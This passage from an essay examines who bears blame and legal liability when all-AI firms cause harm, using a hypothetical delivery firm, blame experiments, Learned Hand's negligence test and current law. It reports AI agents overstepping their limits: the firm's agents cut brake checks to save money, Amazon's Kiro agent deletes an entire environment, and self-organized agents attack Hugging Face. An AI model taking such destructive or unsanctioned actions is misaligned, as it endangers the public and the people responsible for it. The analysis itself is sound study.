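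The hard part is getting the right cases to Ruth. Agents that can't recognize moral problems can't follow an instruction to report them, so she has to describe the problems in other terms, such as a rise in expected injuries. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the delivery firm, Ruth might forget to mention fairness, or she might express it as a number that doesn't measure it. The agents might ignore a limit, or Ruth might overlook evidence of a problem when she reads past decisions. A system can also respond well to immediate reasons but badly to the broader reasons behind them. Baum and colleagues mention a self-driving car that reacts properly to every pedestrian and merging lane but doesn't reflect its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

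So even this job doesn't give the firm a moral grasp of everything it does. If Ruth set a limit to guard against a certain danger, and the agents broke it although the firm could easily have checked, the firm had what it needed to act rightly. The same is true if she approved something she knew was wrong. But if the firm does a new kind of wrong that no limit covers and that nobody could have expected her to find yet, it couldn't have used her judgment in time.

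When Ruth approves something wrong, the firm's blame is often just her blame, because she is its only source of moral judgment. But the firm might also be to blame when she is not. Suppose she forbids any change that would cause more than one extra injury in ten years. Over several months the agents make five changes to the vans, each expected to cause 0.9 extra injuries in ten years. Each is within the limit, but together they can be expected to cause 4.5. Ruth sees none of them, and had good reason to think such changes would be rare. The firm has a record of all five and could have sent her the total, just as the tenure committee could have compared its ballots.

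Here the AI agents are exempt and Ruth has an excuse, yet the firm had the information and a member who would have understood what it meant. If any mixed group can be to blame when none of its members is, this one probably can. An individualist will say that Ruth should have asked for running totals. Perhaps she should have, but the individualist could make a similar objection about anything she overlooked.

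Baum and colleagues would still want Ruth to answer for the injuries. They hold that a person who sets an AI agent's agenda is strictly answerable for what it does, even if she isn't at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. Being answerable in this sense means owing people an explanation. The teacher would then have someone to talk to, but this doesn't imply that Ruth deserves blame.

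### Whom do people blame?

In 2026, *In the loop, out of sync* reported two online experiments on how people assign responsibility when humans oversee AI. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra judged how urgently patients needed care. Astra wrongly gave a low priority to one patient, who died. Participants rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

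The first experiment had 260 participants, each of whom read one of three versions. In the first version, a human was in the loop and had to authorize the system's decisions. In the second, a human was on the loop and would intervene only when necessary. In the third, humans were out of the loop and had effectively given up control once the system was in use. Ratings of Astra were about the same in all three versions. Ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board differed very little between the first two versions, but ratings in both differed clearly from those in the third (p < 0.001 in every case).

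These differences had a Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) above 1.39 for the nurse and above 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. By convention, 0.8 is large. Ratings of the nurse presumably changed most because people don't expect her to prevent what she can't influence.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, used the same three versions but also varied whether the system met two requirements. It had to respond to the reasons the relevant people would think decisive, and its behaviour had to be traceable to at least one person who understood its abilities and limits. Meeting these requirements did not significantly change ratings of Astra or the nurse. It did affect ratings of the IT staff (partial eta squared 0.021) and the board (0.034), and failures of design shifted blame towards them. These effects are statistically clear but fairly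 small.

So people did not blame the nurse significantly less when the system was badly designed, which suggests that they would judge Ruth harshly as a signer even if nobody could have done the job well. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) similarly reports that when a person and an AI system are jointly responsible for a mistake, people shift responsibility onto the person.

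These experiments, like Stuart and Kneer's study, show whom people blame, not who deserves it. If most participants saw little difference between being in the loop and being on the loop, they may have been right, or they may not have considered how little a person can check in three seconds. Participants rated the nurse, the IT staff, the board and the machine, but not the hospital as a whole, so the experiments don't show whether people would blame a mixed group in addition to the humans in it.

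## Who answers when an all-AI collective does harm that no human intended?

Without Ruth, nobody in the delivery firm can tell right from wrong, and no human chose to stop the brake checks. The teacher with the broken leg may find that there is nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List adapts a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, on which there is a gap when three conditions hold:

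- An entity that can act, but isn't fit to be held responsible, does something.
- Nobody else is responsible for it, or nobody is fully responsible.
- If an ordinary person had done the same thing, that person would have been responsible.

The third condition holds here, because a human owner who stopped the checks to save money would be to blame for the crash. With its monthly review, the firm is a group agent, so the first condition also holds if the firm is still exempt. Whether there is a gap then depends on the second condition, and therefore on what the firm's founders, owners and developers did.

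The definition also covers cases like a careful owner's dog biting a visitor, and List accepts that some gaps matter less than others. The firm's case is more worrying than the dog's because people can set up as many such firms as they like and profit from the risks the firms take.

Anyone who blames the firm for the crash has to show that it meets the conditions for blame, and the amount of harm it did is no evidence of that. Arguing that somebody must be to blame and that no human is, so the firm must be, is not enough, because the same reasoning would make List's hurricane a wrongdoer.

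### Could we accept that nobody is to blame?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that a responsibility gap need not be a disaster. People blame others partly to prevent further offences, but a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the faulty system. They also blame others to affirm that the victim matters, but they can do that in other ways, such as by holding a funeral. In the teacher's case, the founders could bring back the brake checks, pay for her treatment and say publicly that nobody should have put her at such risk.

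Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that the gaps are a problem. Champagne (2025) replies that this position is incoherent, because calling something a gap implies that something is missing. That reply depends heavily on the word "gap". Königs could drop the word and say that nobody deserves blame for some of the harms robots cause, just as nobody deserves blame for a hurricane.

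A better objection is that reckless all-AI firms, unlike hurricanes, might become more common if nobody is blamed for them. If people knew that nobody would have to answer for what such firms do, they would have a reason to give the firms the most dangerous work. Someone also has to want to make the repair, because under its original rule the delivery firm never restores a check that costs money.

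### What the founders and developers did

List thinks people are responsible for what a group or an AI system does only to the extent that they played certain roles. It isn't enough that they were somewhere in the chain of causes. For the delivery firm, the roles might look like this:

| Role | Who might have it | What they might have done wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting | Nobody, unless a human mechanic knowingly skipped the checks on the firm's orders | Carried out a plainly dangerous order |
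| Authorizing | The owners, and any regulator that approved the firm | Let the firm operate without asking how it handles danger |
| Design | The founders who wrote the rule, and the developers of the agents | Left moral questions out of the rule, or sold agents for work they couldn't do safely |

None of these people intended the crash, but they can still be to blame for it if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than they should have. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares the user of an autonomous system to a driver with epilepsy who knows she might have a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one. She couldn't control the car then, but she had chosen to take the risk. Similarly, the founders can be to blame even if they didn't foresee that the firm would stop checking brakes, because they should have foreseen that a rule for finding savings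 would sooner or later remove something that kept people safe.

An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a rough test of how much care is enough in 1947. On this test, it is negligent to omit a precaution if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose the founders could have paid someone £10,000 a year to review changes of policy. If the review would have prevented a crash that had a 5% chance of happening each year and would do £1 million of harm, then P × L is £50,000, and it was negligent not to pay for it. One can object to putting a price on a broken leg and still agree that the founders should have spent the money.

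An Amazon outage in December 2025 shows how a design can be negligent. Amazon had assigned its AI coding agent Kiro to fix a fault in a service that shows customers their costs. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani 2026), the agent deleted the whole working environment in order to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. But Amazon already required a second person to approve this sort of change when human engineers made it. Whoever was in charge of that rule knew what kind of mistake it was meant to prevent, yet Amazon hadn't extended it to AI agents.

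Negligence won't account for every harm. List thinks unpredictability alone doesn't excuse manufacturers and operators, but he accepts that a system might do harm even if all the humans involved were careful. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise accepts that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Suppose the founders had tested the firm for a year, paid for the review and fixed everything it found. If the agents then did harm in a way no expert had thought possible, it would be unfair to blame the founders just because they were the only humans around.

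It can also be hard to trace the harm to anyone. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that one general instruction can now lead an AI system to create a team of sub-agents, which obscures the causal link between the user and what happens. This is a better excuse for someone who doesn't know the system can do this. Someone who does know is more like the driver with epilepsy, since the sub-agents' unpredictability is part of the risk.

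These roles can apply even when nobody founded the collective. No human set up the message board whose users attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI ran the agents and designed the tests they were supposed to be doing. Whether anyone at OpenAI was negligent depends on whether they should have expected agents to organize themselves this way and how easily they could have stopped it.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

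When nobody is responsible for a harm, somebody may still be responsible for the absence of a responsible person. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the organizer assigned them the paper. If the organizer never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is responsible, but the organizer is responsible for leaving the paper without a responsible reviewer.

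Jiang and Naumov make the idea precise with an example of two factories on a river. Each has 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, and factory B decides after seeing what A did. Under their definition, a factory is responsible for the dead fish only if it could have guaranteed the fish's survival whatever the other factory did.

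Suppose A dumps its pollutant, so B can no longer save the fish. A couldn't have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have killed them anyway. So neither factory is responsible for the deaths in this sense. But if A had held back, B could have saved the fish, and so would have been responsible if they died. A could therefore have guaranteed that someone would be responsible for any deaths, which makes A responsible for the gap.

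Most people would blame A for poisoning the river, so this is a very demanding test of responsibility for the deaths. The idea of being responsible for a gap is still useful. The founders of the delivery firm could have kept a person in charge of policy changes, and then someone would have had to answer for the brakes. If they left everyone out so that nobody would have to answer, they are to blame for that, even if they couldn't have foreseen this particular crash.

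Jiang and Naumov also prove that if *n* agents each act once, one after another, and a forbidden outcome results, at least one of them is responsible at some level no higher than *n*. That agent might be responsible for the outcome, for the gap, for the lack of anyone responsible for the gap, and so on. But an "agent" here is anything that makes a choice, so the agent responsible in this sense might be the delivery firm's cost agent, which is exempt from blame at every level.

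### Does blaming the firm protect the people behind it?

Suppose instead that people blame the firm. The founders might be delighted, since they could say that they share the teacher's anger and that the firm has let everyone down.

Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, calls this misplaced responsibility. People like to be rid of responsibility, and one way is to hand it to something that can't bear it. One of her examples is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that can find and track targets by itself. A human operator has to enter a password and then order it to fire. But operators who get used to accepting the computer's answer may come to feel that they are only following instructions, although the decision is still theirs.

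Erskine thinks no present AI system is a moral agent, because none has what she calls reflexive autonomy. A machine would have it if it could evaluate and revise the code it runs on, for reasons of its own. Until a machine can do this, she says, its plans are still those of the people who built and operate it. An agent that can rewrite its own code may still lack reflexive autonomy, since it might do so only because someone told it to.

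She counts most states and large companies as moral agents, partly because they can reflect on their own rules and change them. It isn't obvious whether an all-AI firm would qualify. It has the structure of an organization, but she describes organizations as partly made up of human beings. A firm that can revise its rule may have some of this ability to reflect even though its agents lack it, but if the agents can only carry out other people's plans, it is hard to see whose reasons would guide the revision. When founders say today that "the firm decided," they are probably blaming a tool that doesn't meet her standard for moral agency.

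Even if a future firm could rightly be blamed for a harm, its founders wouldn't necessarily be less to blame, because a harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame to divide. Suppose two guards each believe they are the only one on duty, both forget to lock a warehouse, and a thief walks in. Either could have prevented the theft, and neither is less careless because the other forgot too. Erskine likewise says that responsibility need not shrink when agents share it.

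Compensation is a fixed sum to be divided. If the teacher's treatment costs £40,000, every pound the firm pays is a pound the founders don't have to. This may be why it is so natural to think of blame as a fixed sum too.

The firm's abilities can still affect how much blame the founders deserve, though for a different reason. Parents who leave a baby with a well-qualified babysitter have done little wrong if the baby gets hurt, but parents who leave it with the dog have done something terrible. The first parents are less to blame because they had good reason to trust the sitter, not because blaming the sitter reduces their own blame. So if the founders had good evident reason to believe the firm could judge right and wrong, they have a partial excuse. If the firm is exempt from responsibility, and the founders knew or should have known it, they are like the parents who left the baby with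 the dog.

This answers the claim that blaming a firm must excuse its founders, but Erskine also worries that people may use the firm as an excuse even if it is a bad one. Outside observers don't seem to accept such excuses easily, since participants in experiments often blame the human more than the machine. The people involved may accept them more readily because they have more to gain from believing them.

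### Licences and legal representatives

List proposes preventing such gaps in advance. In high-stakes settings, he argues, society should allow a powerful group, such as a company, to operate only if its structures ensure that it is fit to be held responsible. Society should allow an autonomous AI system only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take full responsibility for what it does. In both cases, society could also require enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation.

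An all-AI company is both a group and an AI system, so both proposals seem to apply, but only the second would let it keep operating with a legal representative standing in for it. Under the first, the delivery firm would have to become fit for blame or shut down if society decided that running vans on public roads is a high-stakes activity.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest a similar arrangement for military robots. A person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for the robots' actions in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. Robert Sparrow had objected that it is unfair to hold officers entirely responsible for actions they had no control over. A volunteer has at least agreed to be held responsible, and agreeing can create a duty to explain, apologize and pay. It is less clear that agreeing can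 make anyone deserve blame. If a bishop offers to take the blame for a burglary, the burglar is still the one who did wrong. A representative who signs for a firm without finding out how it works does deserve blame, but for signing carelessly rather than for the harm the firm does.

The proposals might keep a safe all-AI ambulance service off the roads because nobody can show that it understands fairness, even if it would save more lives than the human one. List also mentions an "ethical black box", a device Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed for recording what a system sensed and did, as a flight recorder does. Such records could show whether a harm came from a bad rule, a bad estimate or an agent that ignored an order, but not whether the firm was fit for blame.

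Licences also work only for collectives that somebody registers, and the agents on the message board never applied for a licence. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a registry that would refuse any AI agent without a clear owner. If an agent lost contact with its owner, its credentials would eventually expire, and participating systems would then refuse to deal with it. This might leave a collective like the Board with fewer systems to use, but it wouldn't stop agents from using systems outside the scheme or stealing credentials.

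### Who pays if nobody is to blame?

The teacher may care more about her hospital bill than about who deserves blame, and the law can require someone to pay it without deciding who is at fault. One way is strict liability, which List suggests for AI systems that can't be made responsible but that society wants to use anyway. Owners would have to pay however careful they were, so they would have a reason to make their systems safer and to buy insurance. But a careful owner who pays has done nothing wrong, so strict liability would compensate the teacher but still leave no one to blame.

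Another way is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed while working for them. If a courier drives negligently and runs someone over on her round, her employer usually has to pay, even if the employer chose and trained her well. But the worker must normally have done something legally wrong, and it is not clear that an AI agent can, since it has no legal duties.

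The referee who reminded List that courts judge negligence by an objective standard suggests applying that standard to AI agents. If a court found that an agent had acted unreasonably, whoever used it for their own purposes would have to pay damages. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of human staff, and treats the difficulty of holding the founder vicariously liable as an open problem.

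If the delivery firm is a registered company, the teacher would normally sue the company and not its shareholders, who risk only what they invested. It doesn't matter here whether the three agents are legal persons, because the company already is one. Companies also still have human directors. In Britain, for example, every company must have at least one. This means there is a person to question, but a director doesn't usually have to pay the company's debts, so this is much less than the transfer of responsibility List has in mind.

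### The law in late 2026

No major legal system treats AI agents as persons. In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended looking into a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Robots with this status would have had to make good any damage they caused. Critics said that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility. List replies that such a status needn't excuse the humans involved, just as a company's legal personhood doesn't excuse its managers. The EU has since dropped the idea, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which cites a legal study by Baeyaert that finds other jurisdictions reluctant too. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws against giving AI legal personhood.

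Courts and legislatures have also been unsympathetic to defendants who blame the machine. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot was a "separate legal entity", responsible for its own false statements about bereavement fares. As Medsker and Virmani recount, the tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger C$812. Since January 2026, a Californian law has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm.

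In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to harm them. But the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't at fault. This might not help the teacher much, because the risk agent wasn't defective if it estimated the danger correctly and the founders set the limit too high.

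The EU's AI Act comes closer to List's licences because it imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. But none of these duties requires a system to be fit to be held responsible. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed most of them to December 2027 or August 2028.

All these rules assume there is a human or a company to sue. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its creator dies. The paper suggests borrowing from maritime law, which allows a court to arrest a ship and hear a case against the ship itself. A court could similarly seize an ownerless system's money and servers to pay its victims. As with a ship, the court could do this without anyone believing that the system is to blame.

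### Fining a firm whose members own nothing

The delivery firm's agents have no wages, savings or shares, so a fine can't make them poorer. The firm would pay it, so the loss would fall mostly on its owners, and perhaps on customers through higher prices. That may be fair if the owners were careless, but the fine would also reduce the wealth of owners who inherited their shares last week, as it would in any company.

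An all-AI firm is in one way easier to punish fairly. Erskine points out that sanctions against a state risk hurting its citizens, many of whom have done nothing wrong. A collective of machines that can't suffer has no such members to hurt. But punishing it may still hurt people outside it who depend on it, such as a patient who gets her insulin from one of the firm's vans. Erskine calls this kind of indirect harm "overspill".

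A fine can also change what the firm does, even if the firm understands nothing about wrongdoing. Suppose dropping the brake checks saves £40,000 a year and causes one extra crash every ten years on average. If each crash costs the firm £250,000 in compensation, the expected cost is £25,000 a year, and the firm drops the checks. If a court adds a £250,000 fine for each crash, the expected cost rises to £50,000 a year, and the firm is better off keeping the checks.

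But suppose the firm has only £100,000. It can't lose more than that in a crash, so the expected cost is at most £10,000 a year, and a fine of any size makes no difference. This is why List's suggestion about assets and insurance matters so much for such a firm. If the firm had to keep £500,000 in reserve to stay in business, it would have more to lose. An insurer could do something similar by charging more to cover vans with unchecked brakes.

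A firm that can't judge right and wrong can treat the fine only as an expense, while one that understood what it had done could also take it as condemnation, and might keep the checks even when they were no longer profitable.

The owners of a fined all-AI firm might close it and open another the next day with copies of the same agents and the same rule. Owners of human companies do this too, but they have to rehire the staff. For the fine to have any effect, a court may therefore also have to forbid the rule or make the owners pay personally.
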